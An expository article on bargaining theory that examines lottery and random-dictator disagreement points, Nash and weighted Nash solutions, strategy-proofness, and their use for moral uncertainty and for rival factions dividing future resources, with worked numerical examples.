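# Lottery and random-dictator disagreement points for dividing future resources

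## Bargaining and the outcome if no one agrees

A lottery disagreement point is the assumption that, if rival parties fail to reach a bargain, each gets its expected utility from a lottery over which of them gets its way. The idea belongs to bargaining theory, the branch of game theory that studies how parties split the gains from cooperating. Philosophers have considered it for a single person undecided between moral theories, and it also suits factions that want to divide future resources before anyone knows which faction will control them.

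Suppose two factions, A and B, both want the matter and energy of the long-term future, but whatever one would build is worth nothing to the other. The resource can be divided into, say, 100 units. If the factions never agree on a division, they expect a contest for control that A has a 20% chance of winning and B an 80% chance. What each gets without an agreement depends on whether the outcome is assessed before or after the contest. Beforehand, the expected shares are 20 units for A and 80 for B, but afterward one faction, most likely B, holds all 100 units and the other has none.

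The bargain depends almost entirely on whether the factions negotiate before or after the contest. If they negotiate after B has won, B already has all it could want and A has nothing to offer, so B keeps all 100 units. If they negotiate before the contest, with fallbacks of 20 for A and 80 for B, A will refuse anything below 20 and B anything below 80. Since there are only 100 units, they can both accept only a 20/80 division.

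### Utility, the feasible set and the disagreement point

The 20/80 argument counts a 20% chance of 100 units as worth exactly 20 units, which need not be true of every faction. The mathematician Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, used a measure of preference that has gambles built into it. His Mr Smith may know that he will receive a Buick tomorrow, or he may know only that a coin toss will decide between a Buick and a Cadillac. If Smith can rank all such prospects, and does so consistently, then a utility function exists that assigns a higher number to whatever he prefers and satisfies

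u(pX + (1 − p)Y) = p · u(X) + (1 − p) · u(Y),

where pX + (1 − p)Y is the gamble that yields X with probability p and Y otherwise.

A faction's utilities are defined by its choices between gambles. Suppose faction A's utility is 0 for no resources and 1 for all 100 units. Its utility for 30 units is then the chance of winning everything, and otherwise getting nothing, that A would accept as an even swap for 30 units. If that chance is 30%, and the same pattern holds for every other amount, A's utility is linear in resources, so twice the resources are exactly twice as good. If A would insist on a 55% chance, the first units matter more to A than the last ones. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so comparing A's and B's utility numbers does not show which faction is more satisfied.

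Each possible outcome is a pair of numbers, A's utility and B's utility, and the feasible set is the set of all attainable pairs. Nash pointed out that the feasible set is convex because it includes gambles. If two outcomes are available, tossing a suitably weighted coin between them gives any point on the straight line joining them. With linear values, the feasible set for the two factions is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its sloping edge, where the whole resource is used, is the Pareto frontier, the options from which no party can gain without another losing. If the first units of the resource matter more than later ones, the frontier bulges outwards. For example, a faction whose utility is the square root of its share gets 0.71 from half the resource, rather than 0.5.

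The disagreement point is the pair of utilities the parties get if they reach no agreement. No party accepts less than its disagreement value. Soileau (2008), in *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*, explains why, using a case in which a fair draw between two people settles a failed negotiation. Either person can secure the draw's expected value by refusing to bargain, so neither will agree to less.

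Nash's 1950 paper deals with the outcome of disagreement only briefly because it covers situations in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. If Bill and Jack fail to trade, each keeps his own goods. But two factions heading for a contest will each go on to do things that matter a great deal to the other, so it is not obvious what "no agreement" means for them. Nash took up this harder case in 1953. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a formal study of cooperation between agents too far apart to interact, describes his answer. Each side chooses the action it would take if talks broke down, knowing that the final bargain will depend on those choices, and the equilibrium of this game of threats determines the disagreement point. So even in standard theory, the choice of disagreement point has to be justified.

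### The Nash solution

In most problems many agreements leave both parties above their fallbacks. The Nash solution is the agreement x that maximizes the product of the parties' gains,

(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement values. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give a quick illustration. An option with gains of 4 and 4 has a product of 16, and one with gains of 2 and 6 has a product of 12, so the even option wins although the gains add up to 8 either way.

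In Nash's barter example, the trade with the largest product of gains has Bill giving Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gives up goods worth 8 to him for goods worth 20, and Jack gives up goods worth 4 to him for goods worth 9. Their gains are 12 and 5, and the product is 60. If Bill also gave Jack his box, the gains would be 8 and 6, and the product would be 48. Doubling all of Jack's numbers would double both products and leave their ranking unchanged, so the method doesn't require comparing Bill's satisfaction with Jack's.

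Nash proved that maximizing the product of the parties' gains is the only rule that meets four conditions for a reasonable bargain. Rescaling either party's utility should not change the outcome. No available alternative should be better for both parties. If their situations are mirror images, their gains should be equal. Finally, removing options they would not have chosen should leave the bargain unchanged, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

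The proof starts by setting both disagreement values to zero and rescaling the two utilities so that the feasible point with the largest product of utilities is (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that sum to more than 2. If one did, convexity would make the whole line segment from it to (1, 1) feasible, and the product would exceed 1 somewhere on that segment. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If the square were the feasible set, symmetry and efficiency would make (1, 1) the solution. The feasible set is part of the square and contains (1, 1), so by independence the solution is the same.

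Independence is the condition people dispute. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, mention Luce and Raiffa's worry that a party whose best attainable result improves may reasonably aspire to more, even if nobody expected to settle on that result. Other solutions drop it, but the Nash solution remains the usual choice in applied work. According to *Rational Bargaining* (2026), economists commonly use it, or a generalization of it, to model prices between firms in a supply chain, wages, and contracts between health care providers and insurers.

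### Unequal parties and bargaining strength

Nash assumed equal bargaining skill. Without that assumption the parties can carry different weights, and the weighted Nash solution maximizes

(u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^p₂,

with weights p₁ and p₂ that add up to 1. For the factions the natural weights are the chances of winning, 0.2 and 0.8. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, whose parties are moral theories, use the agent's degree of belief in each theory. They note a convenient property of the exponents: if B split into two identical factions with weights of 0.4 each, the product would be the same as before, since multiplying powers of one number adds the exponents. Bargainers gain nothing by counting themselves twice.

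Suppose both factions have linear values and a contest would destroy a tenth of the 100 units whoever won. Before the contest, A expects 20% of the remaining 90 units, which is 18, and B expects 72. An agreement saves the other 10 units. The unweighted formula maximizes the product of the factions' gains, so each gains 5 and the division is 23/77. The weighted formula maximizes the weighted product, which is about 6.1 when A gains 2 and B gains 8, compared with 5 for an even split, so the division is 20/80.

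Other fallbacks give other results, all for the same 100 units:

| Fallback (A / B) | Nash solution | Weighted Nash solution (0.2 / 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0, nobody gets anything | 50 / 50 | 20 / 80 |
| 18 / 72, costly contest still to come | 23 / 77 | 20 / 80 |
| 20 / 80, free contest still to come | 20 / 80 | 20 / 80 |
| 0 / 100, B has won | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |

The chances of winning can enter the bargaining formula through the fallback, the weights, or both. If the weights reflect those chances, even a fallback of zero for everyone gives 20/80 here, so the lottery adds nothing in this simplest case unless the formula is unweighted. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the unweighted formula, so degrees of belief enter only through the fallback. No weighting can change the outcome in the last row, because B's fallback is everything. A's 20% chance then counts for nothing, and B would need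 some separate reason to honour the odds from before the contest.

The table also supports the general rule that, other things equal, a party that stands to gain little from agreement is in a strong bargaining position. Under the unweighted formula, two parties dividing 100 units with fallbacks of zero get 50 each. If B's fallback rises to 40 while A's stays at zero, they split the remaining 60 units equally, so A gets 30 and B gets 70. B now gains only 30 by agreeing, down from 50, and A knows that a breakdown would hurt B less than before. B therefore ends up with 20 more units.

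Maximizing the weighted product is equivalent to maximizing p₁ log(u₁ − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂ − d₂), so the effect of a concession depends on the proportional change in a party's gain, u − d. Taking one unit from a party whose gain is 2 halves that gain, while taking one unit from a party whose gain is 20 reduces it by a twentieth. With equal weights, a one-unit concession therefore lowers the product least when it comes from the party with the larger gain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found that a party with nearly all the weight can still do badly if its fallback is bad enough.

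### Random dictatorship

The 20/80 fallback has a counterpart in voting theory called random dictatorship, which draws one party with a set probability and carries out that party's favourite option. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe it as a lottery among voters over whose preferences determine the outcome. Drawing A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8 gives the factions expected utilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the same as a free contest. If a party has several equally good favourites, it is unclear which one to carry out, and the other party may not be indifferent between them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set such ties aside. Soileau requires the person drawn to choose, among options equally good for that person, the one that is best for the other.

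The parties can also agree to a lottery, rather than face one only if they fail to agree. Nash allowed that two people might find it fair to let chance decide who benefits, for instance when there is one object and no way to share it. *Rational Bargaining* contains the objection that a rational decision maker would randomize between outcomes only if she were indifferent between them, so the Nash solution is not rational because it can call for randomizing without such indifference. The objection has little force for the two factions, because they can divide the resource outright. If their values are linear, a guaranteed 20/80 split is worth as much to each of them as a lottery with the same odds. If their utilities are the square roots of their shares, the split is worth 0.45 to A and 0.89 to B, compared with 0.2 and 0.8 from the lottery, so both prefer the split.

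A person is morally uncertain when she divides her credence (her degree of belief, from 0 to 1) among moral theories that rank her options differently. Some philosophers treat these theories as bargainers because she resembles a group that disagrees but must act as one, and because bargaining doesn't require a common scale for comparing the theories' values. She could give each theory a chance of dictating her choice equal to her credence in it, and use the resulting expected utilities as the disagreement point. But the bargaining is a metaphor, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept, so no fact determines what would happen if the theories failed to agree. The choice of disagreement point therefore has to rest on how sensible the resulting decisions are.

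## How the lottery is built and what it replaces

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker called Abdullah who has to choose between four applications. He divides his credence between two versions of utilitarianism, the theory that one should do whatever produces the most welfare. The all-species version counts the welfare of every sentient creature, rats included, and the humans-only version counts only that of humans. The two theories value the applications like this:

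| Application | All-species | Humans-only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans, with some harm to animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah's credence is 0.5 in each theory. To build the lottery, he lists the parties, here the two theories, and gives each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. He uses his credences, whereas rival factions would use their estimated chances of winning. He then finds each party's favourite, which is leaflets for the all-species theory and cash for the humans-only theory. Next he records how every party values every favourite, including the other party's. Finally he averages each party's values, using the probabilities as weights:

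All-species: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15

Humans-only: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5

The disagreement point is (15, 5). With any number of parties, party i's fallback is

dᵢ = p₁uᵢ(f₁) + p₂uᵢ(f₂) + … + pₙuᵢ(fₙ),

where fⱼ is party j's favourite and pⱼ is its probability. The formula assumes that each party has a single favourite, so someone has to break any ties first. If Abdullah's credence in the all-species theory were 0.8, the point would be (18, 2).

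Each average uses only one party's numbers, so Abdullah never has to decide whether 10 on one scale means as much as 10 on the other. If he multiplied all the all-species numbers by 100, that theory's fallback would become 1,500, and he would still make the same grant.

Abdullah does not have to hold the draw. Eradication is worth 15 on the all-species theory, the same as the draw, and 9 on the humans-only theory, 4 more than the draw. He can beat the draw on both theories by adding some chance of leaflets. Each percentage point of probability moved from eradication to leaflets adds 0.05 on the all-species scale and takes away 0.09 on the humans-only scale. The product of the gains over the draw is largest with a 7/9 chance of eradication and a 2/9 chance of leaflets, which is worth about 16.1 on the all-species theory and 7 on the humans-only theory. Because his credences are equal, the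 weighted and unweighted Nash solutions are the same.

### Other candidates for the fallback

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list the random dictator point alongside several alternatives. One is the anti-utopia point, which gives every party its worst utility. Abdullah could take that worst utility over all the applications or only over those on the Pareto frontier. Another is a fallback from outside the bargaining problem, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds. The table below gives the Nash solution for each, with and without the rat research, assuming both theories value funding nothing at 0.

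| Fallback | Point without rat research | Solution | Point with rat research | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-utopia, all applications | (10, 0) | Eradication | (−50, 0) | Cash |
| Anti-utopia, Pareto frontier | (10, 0) | Eradication | (10, 0) | Eradication |
| Funding nothing | (0, 0) | Eradication | (0, 0) | Eradication |
| Random dictator | (15, 5) | 7/9 eradication, 2/9 leaflets | (15, 5) | 7/9 eradication, 2/9 leaflets |

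Abdullah would never fund the rat research, since eradication is better on both theories. Yet if the anti-utopia point is computed over all applications, adding the rat research switches the grant from eradication to cash. Without the rat research, eradication has gains of 5 and 9, with a product of 45, and cash has a product of zero because it is the all-species theory's worst option. Adding the rat research lowers that theory's fallback to −50. Cash then has gains of 60 and 10, with a product of 600, and eradication has gains of 65 and 9, with a product of 585. Eradication's extra 5 points on the all-species scale are small relative to a gain of 60, while the 1 point it loses on the humans-only scale is a tenth of that theory's gain from cash.

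The lottery point doesn't move because neither theory ranks the rat research first. An option can't be any party's sole favourite if another is better for someone and worse for no one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think Abdullah should ignore such options, and they count this as a reason to compute the anti-utopia point from the Pareto frontier. Such options don't affect the random dictator point either.

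However, extreme options that one party likes do affect the lottery point. If a fifth applicant proposes a campaign worth 30 on the all-species scale and −200 on the humans-only scale, the campaign becomes the best option on the all-species theory, and the lottery point moves to (20, −95). The Nash solution from there is about (22.4, −47.5), far worse on the humans-only theory than any of the original four applications. The anti-utopia point over the frontier also moves, to (10, −200), but the Nash solution from there is leaflets, at (20, 0). If the fallback were funding nothing, Abdullah would still choose eradication. A defender of the lottery could reply that the campaign is the best option on a theory in which Abdullah has 50% credence, and that an actual draw would pick it half the time.

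Doing nothing is also a problematic fallback, because the theories may disagree about how bad inaction is, and in some decisions inaction is one of the options in dispute. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that no choice of disagreement point is uniquely compelling, and they prove as much as they can without choosing one. Independence from dominated options rules out only the anti-utopia point defined over all options.

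The lottery protects a theory with high credence well. If Abdullah were 99% sure of the humans-only theory, its fallback in the original example would be 9.9 out of 10, so it could lose at most 0.1 in any agreement. An outside fallback doesn't guarantee such a minimum, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that if it is bad enough, a theory with 1% credence can determine the decision.

The lottery also makes the outcome more sensitive to the credences. In another example by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, three options are worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). If the fallback is the anti-utopia point, (0, 0), the weighted Nash solution is the middle option for any credence in the first theory between 0.3 and 0.7. If the fallback is the lottery, the solution is the middle option only for credences between about 0.44 and 0.56. At a credence of 0.6, the fallback is (0.6, 0.4), and the solution gives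 the first theory's favourite a 12% chance and the middle option 88%.

The lottery also replaces disagreement points based on threats. Diffractor's blog post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* discusses a rule in which each side's fallback is the action that maximizes its own utility minus the other side's. Under that rule, a player who acquires an option that he doesn't care about, but that his opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, can demand $500 for not using it. Under the lottery, the option counts only if its owner would use it after winning the draw. The rat research would be a powerful threat against the all-species theory, but the humans-only theory gets 10 from cash and 0 from the research, so it would choose cash if it won.

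Diffractor suggests a different remedy, requiring each side's fallback action to be its best response to the other's, so that each would carry out its action if talks failed. But a game can have many such pairs of actions, and the post offers no principled way to choose one, whereas the lottery gives a single point once the probabilities are fixed. A commenter proposes using whatever happens when bargaining breaks down, but nobody observes the conflicts that people avoid. When the lottery is between rival factions, its probabilities are hard to set for the same reason.

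Anbarci, Rong and Roy study a draw over demands in *Random-Settlement Arbitration and the Generalized Nash Solution*. Two players each state what they want. If the demands are incompatible, with some probability an arbiter imposes one of them, and otherwise both players get nothing. In a random dictatorship, by contrast, the winner gets the option he likes best, whatever he asked for during the talks.

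### Honest ballots and dishonest bargains

To run the draw, an organizer needs to know only which option each party likes best. A party can't gain by naming a different one, because its choice counts only if it wins the draw, and then it gets the option it named.

Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that very few procedures have this property. His result covers voting schemes in which people rank the options and chance may affect the outcome. If voters can never gain by lying, the scheme must be equivalent to a lottery over one-person rules and two-option rules. Under a one-person rule, a single voter's ballot determines the outcome. Under a two-option rule, only two options, fixed in advance, can win, and voting for one never makes it less likely to win. Two-option rules can select something that everyone dislikes, because both options may be poor. If there are at least three options, and the scheme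 must never choose one that every voter ranks below the same alternative, random dictatorship is the only scheme that qualifies.

Gibbard's 1978 paper extended the analysis to procedures in which people can submit more than a ranking. In a comment on Udell's *Abadarian Trades* (2022), Tom Shlomi applies the result to bargaining. He writes that any bargaining solution that is proof against lying is equivalent to a lottery over dictatorships and methods with only two possible outcomes.

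Other schemes have to trade off honesty against other goals. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) compares two schemes for three voters and three options. One picks a random pair of options and holds a vote between them, and the other uses vetoes. In the random-pair scheme, a voter never gains by lying, but the result can fall up to 2/9 short of the maximum on a score that rewards avoiding voters' last choices. The veto scheme always gets the maximum score, but a voter may gain by lying, though never by more than half the difference in value between her best and worst options.

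Random dictatorship also has a drawback, because the ballots contain no information about second choices. *Almost-Nash Sequential Bargaining* (2023) points out that it does poorly when the parties have a clear compromise available. Suppose ten people must choose a location, each wants it as near as possible, and everyone is 1 mile from a central square and 2 miles from each other. They would travel 10 miles in total to the square, but whoever wins the draw will choose her own home, and the other nine will travel 18 miles in total. On average, the total is never more than twice the smallest possible, because the direct route between two homes is never longer than the route through the best location. Each person's distance to a random winner's home is therefore at most her own distance to the best location plus the winner's.

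Using the lottery as the starting point for bargaining makes such compromises possible, but it also brings back the incentive to lie. Each party can work out its own fallback privately once it knows everyone's favourite options, but the Nash formula requires every party's values for all the options.

Abdullah has no reason to misreport his values to himself, but two trustees sharing his job might misreport theirs to each other. Suppose Ana accepts the all-species theory and Hugo the humans-only theory. If both report honestly, the solution gives Ana 16.1 and Hugo 7. Now suppose Hugo says that eradication is worth only 6 to him, although its true value is 9. Their favourites haven't changed, so the fallback still gives Ana 15 and Hugo 5. But Hugo appears to gain only 1 from eradication over the fallback, so the formula cuts the probability of leaflets from 22% to 8%. Hugo's true utility rises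 to 8.25, and Ana's falls to 15.4.

Ana can do the same by claiming that eradication is worth 12 to her when its true value is 15. If Hugo is honest, the formula raises the probability of leaflets to 41%, and Ana gets 17.0. But if they both lie, eradication appears to be worth (12, 6), which is worse than the (12, 8) from a gamble with an 80% chance of cash and a 20% chance of leaflets. The formula then yields nothing better than the lottery.

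| True utilities (Ana, Hugo) | Hugo honest | Hugo claims 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana honest | 16.1, 7.0 | 15.4, 8.25 |
| Ana claims 12 | 17.0, 5.3 | 15, 5 |

Each trustee gains by lying only if the other is honest. If both lie, they lose everything that bargaining could have added to the draw. Shlomi doesn't think this makes bargaining hopeless, because parties can often estimate each other's values, for example when everything at stake has a price. He notes that reading each other's minds during the talks would not be enough, because a party could change its values beforehand or send a successor with different values, and the other side would then have to bargain as if the original values still applied. If the parties can also see each other's histories, he expects those that try to bargain well to succeed. A commenter on Diffractor's post likewise worries that parties may have a reason to change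 their preferences to improve their fallback.

A voting procedure can use the lottery as a fallback without asking voters to report utilities. Each voter hands in two ballots, one naming a possible consensus and the other naming her favourite. If all the consensus ballots agree, that option wins. If they don't, the organizer draws one of the favourite ballots at random, and the option it names wins. With two voters and options worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), both do best by naming the middle option as the consensus, because a voter who blocks it gets only the draw, which is worth 0.5 to her. Each voter needs to know only whether she prefers the proposal to the draw. The procedure doesn't help the voters find a proposal, and each may hold out for one that suits her better.

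### Drawing a policy instead of a party

A lottery can also choose among the policies themselves, for example by giving each the same chance. In the grant-making case, an equal draw among the first three applications is worth (15, 6.3). If Abdullah includes the rat research, the draw is worth (−1.25, 4.75), so adding an irrelevant application can change the lottery's value. The value also depends on how he counts the applications, because two similar leaflet campaigns listed separately would get twice the chance of one.

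Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin (2021), in *Worst Case in Voting and Bargaining*, compare such procedures by what a person is guaranteed if everyone else acts against her. In their example with three people and six outcomes, if each person has a one-in-three chance of dictating, she gets her best outcome with probability 1/3 and may get her worst with probability 2/3. An equal draw over outcomes gives her each of the six with probability 1/6. If each person vetoes one outcome and an equal draw picks from those that remain, she can be certain to avoid her worst, but the others can veto her two best, leaving her an equal chance of her second-worst, third-worst and fourth-worst outcomes.

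A small change to the dictator draw improves its guarantee. If two people name the same outcome and the third names another, the organizer draws equally from those two outcomes and one more. The two opponents can then put at most 1/3 of the probability on the outcome the third person likes least. Bogomolnaia and colleagues compare several procedures and favour the dictator draw for dividing time between activities, and vetoes for choosing an expensive infrastructure project or someone to hold a post for life. They favour the equal draw where the fallback should reveal nothing about people's preferences. When factions want to use the same resources in incompatible ways, the worst case is normal, because a faction that loses the draw gets nothing it values.

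Parties can also bargain directly over the odds of each policy. Suppose two parties have three policies to choose from:

| Policy | Value to party X | Value to party Y |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| c | 0 | 1 |

Drawing a party with equal chances gives a and c a 50% chance each, which is worth 0.5 to each party. Drawing a policy with equal chances is worth 0.47 to X and 0.4 to Y, so both prefer to draw a party. Policy b is worth less than 0.5 to each of them, so splitting its probability equally between a and c makes both better off. Every efficient lottery therefore leaves b out, and the parties only need to agree on the odds between a and c.

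One way to set those odds is to make each party prefer the same share of the possible lotteries to the agreement. The possible lotteries form a triangle with a, b and c at the corners. If the agreement gives a the probability q and c the rest, the lotteries that X prefers fill (1 − q)²/0.6 of the triangle, and those that Y prefers fill q²/0.8. The two areas are equal when q is about 0.54. X does slightly better than Y because it values b more, so more of the alternatives appeal to it, even though the agreement gives b no chance.

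This method doesn't need anyone's probability of winning, but it also can't give a faction less because its chance is 20% rather than 80%. It also rewards lying, since Y could move the odds to 50/50 by claiming to value b at 0.4.

### Copies of a party

Splitting one party into identical copies does not move the lottery point if the copies divide the original party's probability among them. Suppose Abdullah splits the all-species theory into two identical theories with credences of 0.25 each. Each copy's fallback is 0.25 × 20 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15, as before, and the humans-only fallback is still 5. If he instead gave every theory on his list an equal chance, the split would raise the all-species fallback to 16.7 and lower the humans-only fallback to 3.3.

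The unweighted Nash solution changes when he adds the copy, even though the lottery point stays the same. The all-species gain now appears twice in the product, so the solution moves from (16.1, 7) to about (16.5, 6.3). The weighted solution stays at (16.1, 7) because the two copies' exponents of 0.25 add up to the original 0.5.

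## When the lottery gives proportional shares

Factions A and B could agree only on a 20/80 split because those were their chances of winning. Shares must likewise match the chances of winning for any number of parties and any odds if all the parties want the same divisible resource, care only about their own shares, and have values that are linear in resources.

To prove this, call the whole resource 1 and let each party's utility equal its share. Every party's favourite outcome is to have everything, so party i, which wins the lottery with probability pᵢ, has the fallback

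dᵢ = pᵢ × 1 + (1 − pᵢ) × 0 = pᵢ.

An agreement gives the parties shares x₁, x₂, …, xₙ that add up to at most 1, and party i accepts only if xᵢ is at least pᵢ, its probability of winning the lottery. The probabilities add up to 1, so if one party got more than its probability, another would get less than its own and refuse. The only division everyone accepts is xᵢ = pᵢ for every party.

The proof doesn't use the Nash solution or any other bargaining rule. The lottery point is already on the Pareto frontier, so the parties gain nothing by agreeing. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines one faction that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples, with power in the ratio 2 to 1. If both are risk-neutral, neither prefers a guaranteed split of 2/3 to 1/3 over a contest with those odds. For planning purposes, each faction can act as if it already owns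 a smaller universe, 2/3 or 1/3 the size of the real one.

The condition that each party cares only about its own share rules out strong mutual dislike. Suppose each of the 100 units that a faction uses gives it 1 point and takes 2 points from the other faction. The lottery then gives A −140 points and B 40, and a 20/80 division gives the same. But if B uses 55 units and the other 45 stay empty, A gets −110 and B gets 55. Both prefer this, although A ends up with no resources. If the harm per unit were smaller than the benefit, leaving units empty could not help both factions, and the shares would be proportional again.

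If everyone's fallback is zero, every division is acceptable, and the parties need a rule to choose one. The plain Nash solution divides the resource equally, so three factions with chances of 20%, 30% and 50% would each get a third. With two parties, every standard solution also gives equal shares. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, calls a solution standard if it treats parties in identical positions alike, ignores the scale of their utilities, and never picks an outcome when another would be better for everyone.

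The weighted Nash solution does give proportional shares when the disagreement point is zero. It maximizes the sum of pᵢ log xᵢ, where pᵢ is party i's weight and xᵢ is its share. Moving a tiny amount of the resource from party j to party i raises the sum by pᵢ/xᵢ per unit moved and lowers it by pⱼ/xⱼ. At the maximum, these two rates are equal for every pair of parties, so each party's share is proportional to its weight. However, this approach needs a reason for setting a party's weight equal to its chance of winning. With the lottery, the probabilities instead determine what each party could get by refusing to agree.

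### Does the bargaining do any work?

Someone could object that the lottery argument only returns the odds that went into it. In *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice*, Fain, Goel and colleagues (2017) prove a result that supports this objection. Some people are at 0 on a line and others are at 1, and each wants the outcome as close as possible to their own position. If everyone bargains together starting from any point x between 0 and 1, the Nash solution is x, because any move away from x makes the people at one end worse off and they refuse it.

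The two factions are in the same situation if a point on the line stands for B's share. If they start at 0.8 they stay there, and if they started at 0.35 they would stay there too. Bargaining theory doesn't favour either share.

A different bargaining procedure can remove the proportionality. Fain and colleagues propose drawing two people at random, letting them bargain from the current outcome, and using the result as the starting point for the next pair. Suppose 20% of people are at 0 and 80% are at 1. Two people from 1 meet 64% of the time and move the outcome to 1. Two people from 0 meet 4% of the time and move it to 0. A mixed pair can't agree on any change, so the outcome stays where it is. In the long run the outcome is at 1 about 94% of the time (64 out of 68). The average person's expected distance from the outcome is 0.24, compared with 0.32 under random dictatorship, but the minority's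 chance of getting its preferred outcome falls from 20% to 6%.

The objection is right that the 20 and 80 come from the lottery, not the bargaining. But the proof does show that if failed talks really would lead to a contest with those odds, B cannot get 90% however well it negotiates, because A has no reason to accept 10%. Whether the shares should be proportional then depends on whether the lottery correctly describes what happens without an agreement. For two factions, this is a factual question about the contest. When one person splits a charity budget between moral theories, there is no contest for the lottery to describe, so choosing the lottery is very close to choosing proportional shares directly.

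### Values that are not linear

For other kinds of values, each party has a smallest guaranteed share that it would accept in place of the lottery. If party i's utility is 0 for nothing and 1 for everything, this is the share cᵢ for which uᵢ(cᵢ) = pᵢ. A division acceptable to everyone exists only if these minimum shares add up to 100% or less. The table shows these shares for the two factions when both have the same kind of values.

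| Utility of a share s | A's minimum (20% chance) | B's minimum (80% chance) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| √s | 4% | 64% | 68% |
| s | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| s² | 45% | 89% | 134% |

With linear values, the two factions' minimum shares add up to exactly 100%, so only one division is acceptable. With square-root values, 32% of the resource is left over after both factions get their minimum, and A's share can be anything from 4% to 36%. The plain Nash solution, with the lottery as the disagreement point, gives A about 18%.

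This is close to 20%, but not equal to it. A 20/80 division gives A a gain of 0.25 over the lottery and B a gain of 0.09. Moving one percentage point of the resource from A to B lowers A's gain by about 4.5% and raises B's by about 5.9%, so the product of the gains increases. The product is largest at about 18/82.

The departure can be much larger if one party needs very little. Tomasik mentions egoists who mainly want one immortal copy of themselves, which would take almost none of the universe's resources. Suppose A has a 20% chance of winning 100 units, but its utility rises steadily only up to 1 unit, at which point it is completely satisfied. B values every unit equally. A's minimum is then 0.2 units and B's is 80, and the Nash solution gives A 1 unit and B 99. A gets only 1% of the resource, but it is certain to get everything it wants. B gets 99 units instead of the 80 it could expect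 from the contest. Tomasik compares such deals to insurance, which benefits both sides even though the insurer isn't worried about the risk.

If each party's utility is the square of its share, no division is as good for every party as the lottery. In a 50/50 lottery, each side would need about 71% of the resource to do as well, since 0.71² is about 0.5. Tomasik gives the example of an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. A guaranteed half of all matter would produce a quarter of the maximum value, so the agent prefers a coin toss for all of it. He thinks such agents are rare.

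Two such parties can still have proportional chances, because a lottery for the whole resource is the best they can do. If they had to choose a guaranteed division, the Nash solution from a fallback of zero would be 50/50, which is worth only 0.25 to each party, while a coin toss for the whole resource is worth 0.5 to each. *Rational Bargaining* uses an axiom called "no benefit of randomization", which the Nash solution violates. The axiom matters only when the feasible set isn't convex, as is the case here without gambles.

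A party with squared values can sometimes make a deal with a more cautious one. With a 50/50 lottery as the alternative, a party with squared values needs 71% of the resources and a party with square-root values needs 25%, which leaves 4% to bargain over. If the second party had linear values, it would need 50%, and no deal would be possible.

### Parties that want different resources

The proof also assumed that there was only one resource. Suppose that A mostly wants nearby resources and B mostly wants distant ones. If x is the fraction of the nearby resources that goes to B, and y is the fraction of the distant ones, their utilities are

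A: 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

B: x + 100y.

Each faction values all the resources together at 101, so a 50/50 lottery is worth 50.5 to each. In the Nash solution, A takes all the nearby resources and B takes all the distant ones, and each gets 100. Giving either faction one more point would mean taking 100 from the other.

With chances of 20/80, the lottery is worth 20.2 to A and 80.8 to B. The Nash solution still gives each faction the resources it prizes. To see why, suppose each faction starts with its proportional share of both resources and they trade. A swaps its 20% of the distant resources for B's 80% of the nearby ones. A gives up 0.2 points and gains 80, and B gives up 0.8 points and gains 20, so both end up with 100.

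The plain Nash solution gives the same division as long as A's chance of winning is between about 2% and 98%. If the nearby resources were 1% of all matter, A would get 1% of the matter whether its chance was 20% or 80%. Below 2%, B would gain almost nothing from the swap, so A also has to give up some of the nearby resources.

### Counting the probabilities twice

When the parties have something to gain by agreeing, the plain and weighted Nash solutions can give quite different results. Tomasik's main example is a conflict between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. Each side's utility is 0 if it loses and 100 if it wins. The ecologists may care more about large animals and the diversity of species than about the number of insects, so the welfarists can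 get a lot of what they want at little cost to them. Tomasik illustrates this with the curved frontier

y = 100 − x²/100,

where x is the welfarists' utility and y is the ecologists'.

If the welfarists have a 20% chance of winning, the lottery point is (20, 80). The acceptable agreements on the frontier run from (20, 96), where the ecologists get all the benefit, to (44.7, 80), where the welfarists do. Any of these could be stable, because if one side insists on its part, the other can do no better than accept the rest. To choose one, Tomasik lists the product of the gains at intervals and finds the maximum near (34, 88). For an exact answer, set the derivative of

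(x − 20)(20 − x²/100)

to zero. This gives 3x² − 40x − 2000 = 0, so x is 33.3 and y is 88.9. The weighted Nash solution, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, is about (26.2, 93.1). The welfarists' gain over the lottery falls from 13.3 to 6.2, and the ecologists' gain rises from 8.9 to 13.1.

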